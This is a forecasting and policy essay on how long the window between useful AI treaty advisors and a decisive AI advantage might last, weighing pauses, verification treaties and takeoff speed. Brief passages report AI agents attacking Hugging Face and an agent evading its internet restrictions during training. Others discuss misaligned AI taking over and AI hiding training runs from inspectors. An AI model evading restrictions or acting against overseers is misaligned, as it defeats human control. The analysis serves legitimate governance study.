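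This is a good argument for negotiating early, but the winner might still break its promise, particularly if it had a decisive advantage. Better forecasting could also make the bargain harder to reach. If the minister's advisor showed convincingly that her country would win, her government would have less reason to sign. So waiting for a better advisor before negotiating this kind of agreement could be a mistake, even if the window were long.

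People can also postpone a problem until AI can help with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a temporary international agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the solar system, so that people can use superintelligence to think about how to govern space before anyone claims it.

### Bringing useful advice forward

One way to lengthen the interval is to develop useful AI advisors sooner. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues that people can speed up particular uses of AI without waiting for general progress. Companies are probably already building the obviously profitable tools, so extra effort might bring those forward by only weeks or months. It might bring forward tools that are less profitable or harder to imagine by many months or even years. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it would be hard to bring any important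 tool forward by decades. These estimates are judgements about how well markets work, and the paper offers no measured cases to support them.

A ministry that wants an AI treaty advisor could try several suggested methods. Its staff could collect examples of past negotiating mistakes and write tests that show whether a system would have avoided them. Engineers could build software, known as scaffolding, around an existing model so that the model can search the ministry's files and check its own work. Officials could ask AI companies to set aside chips for this research. The ministry could also remove obstacles unrelated to the technology itself, such as purchasing rules that keep the model off secure computers.

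In the forecasting contests of 2026, the ten best bots matched professional forecasters while the full field of bots lagged well behind, which supports building specialised systems. Most of the methods can also be used without the agreement from rivals that slowing down a dangerous use of AI often requires.

A small gain in time could have a large effect if it changed the order in which two capabilities arrive. Suppose that in January AI becomes able to hide a training run from inspectors, and AI that can detect the deception is due in March. Inspectors could not catch a cheat for two months. If engineers delivered the detector three months early, there would be no gap.

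The main objection is that such work could speed up AI progress in general. Carlsmith lists this among his concerns about using AI for safety, along with companies using the idea as an excuse for reckless development. How much the work would speed up AI depends on the method. Examples of diplomatic mistakes probably help AI research very little, but scaffolding that lets a model work reliably for a week could help a great deal.

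As a rough calculation, if a decisive advantage is five years away, and the work makes a treaty advisor useful six months sooner but also speeds up all AI progress by 1 per cent, the window closes about 18 days earlier but is still more than five months longer. The speed-up would have to reach about 11 per cent to cancel the whole gain. One ministry's project is unlikely to cause that much acceleration, though a popular new training method might.

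Some of the tools could also cause harm. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt warn that coordination tools could help a small group take power and keep it. Tools for making binding commitments could lock people into choices they made before they were wise enough to choose well.

### When to slow down

The other way to lengthen the window is to delay its closing, and the effect depends on when the delay happens. Suppose governments can stop AI progress for a year. If they do it before advisors are useful, the window opens and closes a year later and stays the same length. If they do it after advisors become useful, the window is a year longer. The earlier pause still gives people time for elections and treaties, but without useful AI advice.

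Carlsmith gives a similar reason for using a limited amount of restraint in the sweet spot. If people wait until after it, they have to work with AI that could take over.

Waiting to pause until AI can give useful advice but doesn't yet confer a decisive advantage is risky, because by then AI is likely to be good enough to drive very rapid progress if anyone uses it for AI research. If development is running at ten times the recent pace, halting a month late allows as much extra progress as ten months at the recent pace. A pause also limits how much the advisors can improve. Carlsmith notes that if people rely heavily on holding back AI capabilities, their safety work can't benefit from more capable AI.

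Carlsmith also doubts that the budget is fixed. An early slowdown would give governments practice in building coalitions, get them to set up the necessary infrastructure, and make later restraint seem realistic. All-out racing would create momentum against restraint.

For a treaty, his doubt seems stronger than the original argument. Officials can't cap a country's chips at a month's notice if they have never counted them. Political support for an emergency halt may well be limited, but governments can keep using inspectors and monitoring devices, so they could set these up before the window opens and save the strictest limits for later.

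### A ten-year delay by treaty

The most detailed proposal for a long delay is *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The scenario, which the project calls Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

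The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies design them and few factories make them. Inspectors then trace existing chips through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of these chips. The chips go to licensed data centres where each country can check what the other is doing. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

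The plan has four principles:

- Ban rapid acceleration driven by automated AI research, so that progress continues at a more ordinary pace.
- Make companies publish how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Let companies in several countries reach similar levels of capability.
- Make the progress reversible in case the deal fails.

Both countries raise a shared limit on AI capability. In the mid-2030s they pause at AI that matches top human experts and put very large numbers of these AIs to work on alignment. Kokotajlo thinks humans alone would probably need more than a decade for this research, but he finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AIs working at 100 times human speed could finish it in a few years. If they fail, the pause can continue. The plan therefore puts its longest pause where Carlsmith's argument would put it, but begins the controls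 years earlier.

Life would still change very quickly. In the scenario, the economy grows by up to 100 per cent a year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036–37. A minister in 2036 would have ten years that she might not otherwise have had, but she would also have many more decisions to make in that time.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a longer delay, potentially lasting decades, until people can develop superintelligence safely. It concedes that the agreement would give up America's lead, risk leaks of sensitive information and impose costs on industry.

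Plan A's supporters chose about ten years for several reasons. Agreements tend to collapse eventually. Chips and algorithms improve, so a dangerous AI might one day need so few machines that inspectors could never find them. And a government that had hidden 1.5 per cent of its chips might use them to start its own takeoff, although the AI Futures Project calculates that this would take more than a decade.

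### The pauses that companies actually made

The companies' own pauses in 2026 were much shorter. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks.

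In late September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a wider pause on training, testing and other use of its most capable models where they could use tools. It set no end date and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Withholding a release doesn't necessarily slow research, since a company can still use the model internally.

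In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei asked for an extra year or two. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and then cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in the evaluators, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he said Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns.

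| Pause or proposal | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's pause in some reinforcement learning | 2 weeks |
| Anthropic's pause in riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| Amodei's proposal | 1 to 2 years |
| Plan A | About 10 years |

Amodei's proposal is 26 to 52 times as long as OpenAI's August pause, and Plan A's delay is about 260 times as long. The pause also covered only part of one company's work. It shows that a leading company can stop some training when it sees a specific danger, but it is weak evidence that the industry could stop for a year.

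A company that pauses alone also delays the frontier by no more than its lead. In May, OpenAI's public models were two to three months ahead of Google's and Anthropic's. If OpenAI had stopped completely then, a rival would have reached the same level by August. Anthropic's revised safety policy of February reflects this problem. The company dropped its promise to pause whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

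### Whether a deal would last, and who would join

The past agreements that Astral Codex Ten cites varied in how long they lasted. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for a few decades. Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan's own analysis gives about a 48 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 6 per cent a year, and the deal would have a 72 per cent chance of lasting five years intact and a 27 per cent chance of lasting 20. This is a reason to do the most important work early in a pause.

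The deal may also never begin. Kokotajlo says the authors put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent, while Friedman gives their range as 3 to 15 per cent. Friedman argues that the two governments could both fear AI and still find no terms that both would accept. Washington might reject a deal that let Chinese companies catch up, and Beijing would see one that preserved America's lead as containment. China's leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control themselves.

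He also points out that much of the necessary verification work hasn't started or isn't on track, and that countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would bargain for their own interests. He would start with smaller measures, such as crisis hotlines, limited inspections and shared tests for specific dangers. These would be easier to agree on, but wouldn't by themselves lengthen the interval by much.

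Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. If he is right, the United States would gain more time than the roughly seven months by which Chinese models have trailed. But Chinese companies would have less to copy and more reason to do their own research, so the effect might fade.

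One measure he suggests for the United States is requiring companies to use 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and 20 per cent for research. This would be particularly useful for lengthening the window because it would slow AI research without taking chips from the minister's advisor.

Limits on large data centres may not be enough. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader warned that researchers might discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted strict limits on sharing research. One of the scenario's authors replied that such limits would have some benefits but make it harder for the public to judge AI risks. Another reader pointed out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could secretly run it and break the deal.

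### Chips that pile up during a pause

The last objection applies even if everyone keeps the agreement for its full term. If companies keep building data centres during the pause, they will have far more chips when it ends. Kokotajlo says that if the deal broke down, the race might resume with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. If computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it would take about two years to grow tenfold and four to grow a hundredfold.

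To see how much of the added time this could take away, suppose a decisive advantage needs eight years' worth of progress after full automation, AI research starts that period at four times the recent pace, and the growing stock of chips doubles that pace every year. The pace would roughly double each year if the stock of chips grew 3.3-fold a year and duplicated work reduced the benefit (λ of 0.6 in Whitfill and Wu's model). Assume also that progress stops completely during the pause.

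| Length of pause | Time from the end of the pause to a decisive advantage | Total, if chips pile up | Total, if the stock of chips is frozen during the pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 months | 15 months | 15 months |
| 1 year | 9 months | 21 months | 27 months |
| 2 years | 5 months | 29 months | 39 months |

If chips accumulate during a pause, a one-year pause delays the decisive advantage by only six months, and a two-year pause by 14. The window is still longer than with no pause, but its last stretch, when the most dangerous AI is arriving, shrinks from 15 months to five. This could be worthwhile if people used the pause to make that stretch safer. If they only waited, they would have less time to react when they most needed it.

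If the deal breaks down, Plan A proposes destroying the chips that countries have added since it began. Each government could hold a switch that disables the other's new chips, or the two could build their new data centres in third countries, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone. Friedman objects that a government that expected to lose its data centres might seize them or strike first, and that a false alarm could lead one side to destroy the other's by mistake. Destroying chips also wouldn't remove what researchers had learned during the deal, so the race would restart with better software.

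Governments could instead restrict the supply of chips from the start. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement preferred this, and thought it would gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios even if algorithms kept improving. Restricting supply would avoid most of the problem of stockpiled chips, but leave fewer chips to run useful advisors.

### What governments have agreed

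Governments have so far agreed to talk about advanced AI and to let companies oversee themselves. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. The next exchange is due by November. Four days after the announcement, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord cannot be enforced in court. A few days before the signing, Trump had said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

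New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. Neither measure caps computing power or lets one country inspect another's data centres.

If the minister's government began work on a treaty in January 2027, then on the timetable above the treaty would be fully in operation in early 2029 with AI help and in late 2030 without it. Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

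## The interval worked out for fast and gradual takeoff

If the minister's treaty can't be in full operation before early 2029, she needs to know whether the window will still be open then. The formula W = D1/s1 + D2/s2 + L gives an answer once someone chooses the five inputs. Only s1, the speed-up before full automation of AI research, has been measured much, and those measurements come from one company. The values here are round numbers for two illustrative cases.

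| Input | Fast takeoff | Gradual takeoff | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1, progress from useful advisors to full automation | 2 years' worth | 2 years' worth | Assumption |
| s1, speed-up over that stretch | 1.3 | 1.3 | Published figure, the low end of METR's range |
| D2, progress from full automation to a decisive capability | 4 years' worth | 4 years' worth | Assumption |
| s2, speed-up over that stretch | 5 | 1.3 | Assumption |
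| L, physical lag | 6 months | 3 years | Assumption |

Some published figures are close to the assumed values for s2 and L. The median starting speed in Forethought's simulation corresponds to an s2 of about 4. For L, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a misaligned AI could move against humans as early as 2030, after automating enough of the economy to survive without them. Superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 in that scenario, so the lag is a little over two years.

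At 1.3 times the recent pace, two years' worth of progress takes 1.54 years. The four years' worth of progress after full automation takes 0.8 years in the fast case and 3.08 years in the gradual one.

Fast: W = 2/1.3 + 4/5 + 0.5 = 1.54 + 0.80 + 0.50 = 2.84 years

Gradual: W = 2/1.3 + 4/1.3 + 3 = 1.54 + 3.08 + 3.00 = 7.62 years

Suppose also that the window opens in December 2026. AI research is fully automated in mid-2028 whether takeoff is fast or gradual. The window closes in October 2029 if takeoff is fast and in July 2034 if it is gradual. On the invented timetable, the treaty would be fully operating about eight months before the fast-takeoff window closes if AI helps, and a year after it closes if AI doesn't. But if the treaty is meant to stop automated research from accelerating out of control, its deadline is mid-2028, which it would miss even with AI help.

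### Changing one input at a time

Each row of this table changes one input and leaves the others as they were. The results are in years.

| Change | Fast takeoff | Gradual takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| Advisors useful one year earlier | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| Advisors useful only at full automation (D1 = 0) | 1.3 | 6.1 |
| Advisors useful two years later | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| s1 = 1.9 | 2.4 | 7.1 |
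| s2 = 1.3 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| s2 = 3 | 3.4 | 5.9 |
| s2 = 10 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| D2 = 8 | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| L = 6 months | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| L = 3 years | 5.3 | 7.6 |

Getting a useful advisor one calendar year earlier adds a year to the window in both cases, because the window opens earlier but closes at the same time. That year lengthens the fast window by 35 per cent and the gradual one by 13 per cent, so an early advisor is worth more to someone who expects a faster takeoff. A two-year delay is likewise worse in the fast case, where the advisor would arrive more than five months after full automation and the minister would have ten months left, six of them physical lag.

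The physical lag matters as much as takeoff speed. The two windows differ by 4.8 years, of which 2.3 come from takeoff speed (s2) and 2.5 from the lag (L). A fast takeoff followed by a three-year lag gives a slightly longer window (5.3 years) than a gradual takeoff followed by a six-month lag (5.1). The minister therefore needs an estimate of the lag as well as of takeoff speed.

Raising s2 also has a diminishing effect. Going from 3 to 10 shortens either window by almost a year, but going from 10 to infinity would shorten it by less than five months, because the second stretch is already short when s2 is 10.

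Doubling D2 adds about ten months in the fast case and three years in the gradual one. The longest figure, 10.7 years, assumes more than six years of gradual progress after full automation, which may be too many. In the August update of the AI Futures Project, the forecaster Brendan Halstead argues that if AI also automated chip research, going from an automated coder to AI that matches top experts would be quite unlikely to take more than five years. His model doesn't include automated chip research, so he caps this period at two, five or ten years in three quarters of his simulations. In a quarter of them he also sets a minimum of six months, to allow for unmodeled delays.

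### A higher value for s1

The illustration's 1.3 is lower than recent estimates. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's report, put it at 1.5 or more. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR concluded the rate was about twice what it had been, but would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research.

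This uncertainty has a fairly small effect on the fast window. At 1.9, METR's central estimate on Anthropic's index, the window shrinks from 2.8 years to 2.4, and at 3 it shrinks to 2.0. Across METR's whole range, the window changes by about ten months, which is less than the effect of a one-year error in the opening date.

The gradual case is harder to reconcile with METR's figure. If AI progress is already 1.9 times the old rate, an s2 of 1.3 means that progress slows once AI can do all the research. Slower growth in the supply of chips could cause that, or METR's figure may be too high. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for why METR's estimate across all developers is lower, at 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the acceleration is presumably an artefact, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the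 pace stays at 1.9 for both stretches and the lag is still three years, the gradual window is 6.2 years.

Gains in staff productivity overstate s1, because the pace of progress rises by much less than productivity does. Using the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's employees reported would make the first stretch too short, at two months.

### Published forecasts as window lengths

Forecasters rarely publish a window length, but some publish estimates from which it can be calculated. In the April update of the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Their earlier estimates of the time from automated coder to superintelligence were about a year and a half for Kokotajlo and two years for Lifland. Adding these gives superintelligence around the end of 2029 for Kokotajlo and in mid-2032 for Lifland. If the window opens in December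 2026, it lasts about 3 years on Kokotajlo's estimates and 5.5 on Lifland's, before any physical lag. A six-month lag would make it 3.5 and 6 years, and a three-year lag would make it 6 and 8.5.

Strictly, medians don't add like this. Suppose each of two stages has a 60 per cent chance of taking one year and a 40 per cent chance of taking four. The median for each stage is one year. If the stages are independent, the chance that both take one year is only 36 per cent, and the median total is five years rather than two. If a quick first stage always came with a quick second one, the median total would be two years. The AI Futures Project's model links early automation to fast takeoff, so the sums are probably less misleading than if the stages were independent, but they may still be too short.

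The calculation also combines takeoff estimates from the December 2025 update with coder dates from the April update. In August the AI Futures Project began to simulate the time it takes to retrain a model with new algorithms, which slowed its simulated takeoffs somewhat. It also made clear that its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause would lengthen any window calculated from them.

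The interval can also be estimated without adding medians, by adjusting a scenario's timeline to the observed pace of progress. In the scenario *AI 2027*, takeoff, from full automation of coding to superintelligence, happens during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that quantitative measures of AI progress had moved at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. If that continued, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By July, preliminary data suggested 75 per cent, which would put superintelligence at about the end of 2028. Measured from December 2026, the two estimates leave two to two and a half years, not counting physical lag. However, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and staff to grow more slowly than before, which would delay superintelligence unless automation made up for it.

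### The November forecasts

METR's report made most of these dates obsolete. Five days after it came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected full automation of AI research in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

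They used several methods, which gave dates more than a year apart. The next table converts those dates and two older forecasts into windows starting in December 2026. The last two columns add the illustration's remaining terms, which total 1.3 years for a fast takeoff and 6.1 years for a gradual one.

| Method or forecaster | Full automation | Years until then | Fast window | Gradual window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
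| AI Futures Model, only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
| Trend in research taste | July or September 2027 | 0.6–0.8 | 1.9–2.1 | 6.7–6.9 |
| Trend in Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7.1 |
| Trend in self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| Kokotajlo in August | End of 2028 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 8.2 |
| Kwa, 99 per cent automation | Mid- to late 2032 | 5.6–6.0 | 6.9–7.3 | 11.7–12.1 |

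The earliest date deserves the least weight. Lifland and colleagues got it by keeping only the simulations in which AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. In August, the chance of such a speed-up had been less than 4 per cent even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, their most aggressive. The remaining simulations are therefore unusual runs of a model that its makers now think was wrong somewhere. When Lifland and colleagues also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

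The other methods are simpler, and their agreement on 2027 or the first half of 2028 is only somewhat reassuring, because several of them extrapolate data from the same company, some of it self-reported. The forecasters call METR's report the biggest influence on their change of mind, and say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. In August a reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* had pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts weren't converging. Three months later, after reading METR's report, both expected full automation in 2027. Lifland's median had been around 2030, so it moved by about three years, which is longer than the entire fast window in the illustration, and it could move back.

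Mowshowitz had expected an acceleration all along, and thinks some people are now overreacting. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of full automation in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but says he would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

Kwa's forecast dates from February, before any of this, and his model deliberately leaves out several things that could speed up automation. He assumed that AI was already multiplying research labour by 1.33 to 2 in January 2026, so METR's finding of a strong effect by October doesn't refute his forecast. His date for 99 per cent automation depends mostly on how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much each gain in capability increases automation. Even so, he thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone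 deliberately slows it.

### What a window of a year would require

Some reactions to METR's report imply a window of a year or less. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, Lifland worries that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months, and Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months.

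The formula can also be solved for the s2 needed for a window of one year from December 2026, assuming D2 is 4 and there is no physical lag. If full automation comes in February 2027, about nine and a half months remain for four years' worth of progress, which requires an s2 of about 5, as in the fast illustration. If it comes in September 2027, only two and a half months remain and s2 has to be about 19. The fastest start in Forethought's simulation corresponds to an s2 of 16. With a six-month lag, even the February date would require an s2 of almost 14.

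The published numbers therefore allow a one-year window, but only if there is hardly any lag and either full automation arrives at the earliest date, takeoff is extreme, or D2 is well below 4. Lifland's and Christiano's warnings may also refer to an earlier event than the one that closes the window. Mowshowitz distinguishes the point of no return from a visible takeover by AI. People could lose the ability to change course while the AI was still months or years from having the factories and weapons to dominate everyone.

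### What the formula leaves out

AI becomes capable of different tasks at different times, so no single value of D1 is right for every decision. For short-range forecasts, the fast window began in the summer of 2026 and lasts a little over three years. For bargaining advice that becomes useful in December 2028, it lasts ten months. The November forecasts suggest the latest date the window could plausibly open. An AI that can do all white-collar work can do a diplomat's work, so the technical ability to advise on a treaty should arrive no later than such an AI does. This doesn't establish whether the minister could trust the system.

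The interval also differs between actors. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training its three unreleased models between July and October. Its staff can therefore use a new model months before a ministry can. If the minister always gets hers six months late, her window opens six months late but closes on the same day as everyone else's, so in the fast case she has 2.3 years instead of 2.8. The delay matters more after full automation. If progress is five times as fast as it has been recently, a six-month-old system is behind the one it may have to help her contain by as much progress as recently took two and a half years.

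The sensitivity table changes one input at a time, but the inputs are probably correlated. A high s1 likely goes with a high s2, and perhaps with a shorter L. The opening date may also be linked to the date of full automation. Halstead suggests in the August update that "epistemics and alignment" could become the bottleneck in automating coding. If so, the weaknesses that keep AI from giving sound advice would also slow its research, and an interval that opened late would also close later.

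Some inputs move in opposite directions. Kokotajlo has suggested that late automation means more chips and a faster takeoff, in which case a long first stretch would come with a very short second one. But if most of the inputs move together, the mixed cases in the middle of the table are less likely than the two at its ends. If the fast and gradual illustrations are equally likely, the average window is 5.2 years, but neither is within two years of that average. A minister who planned for the average would be more than two years late in the fast case.
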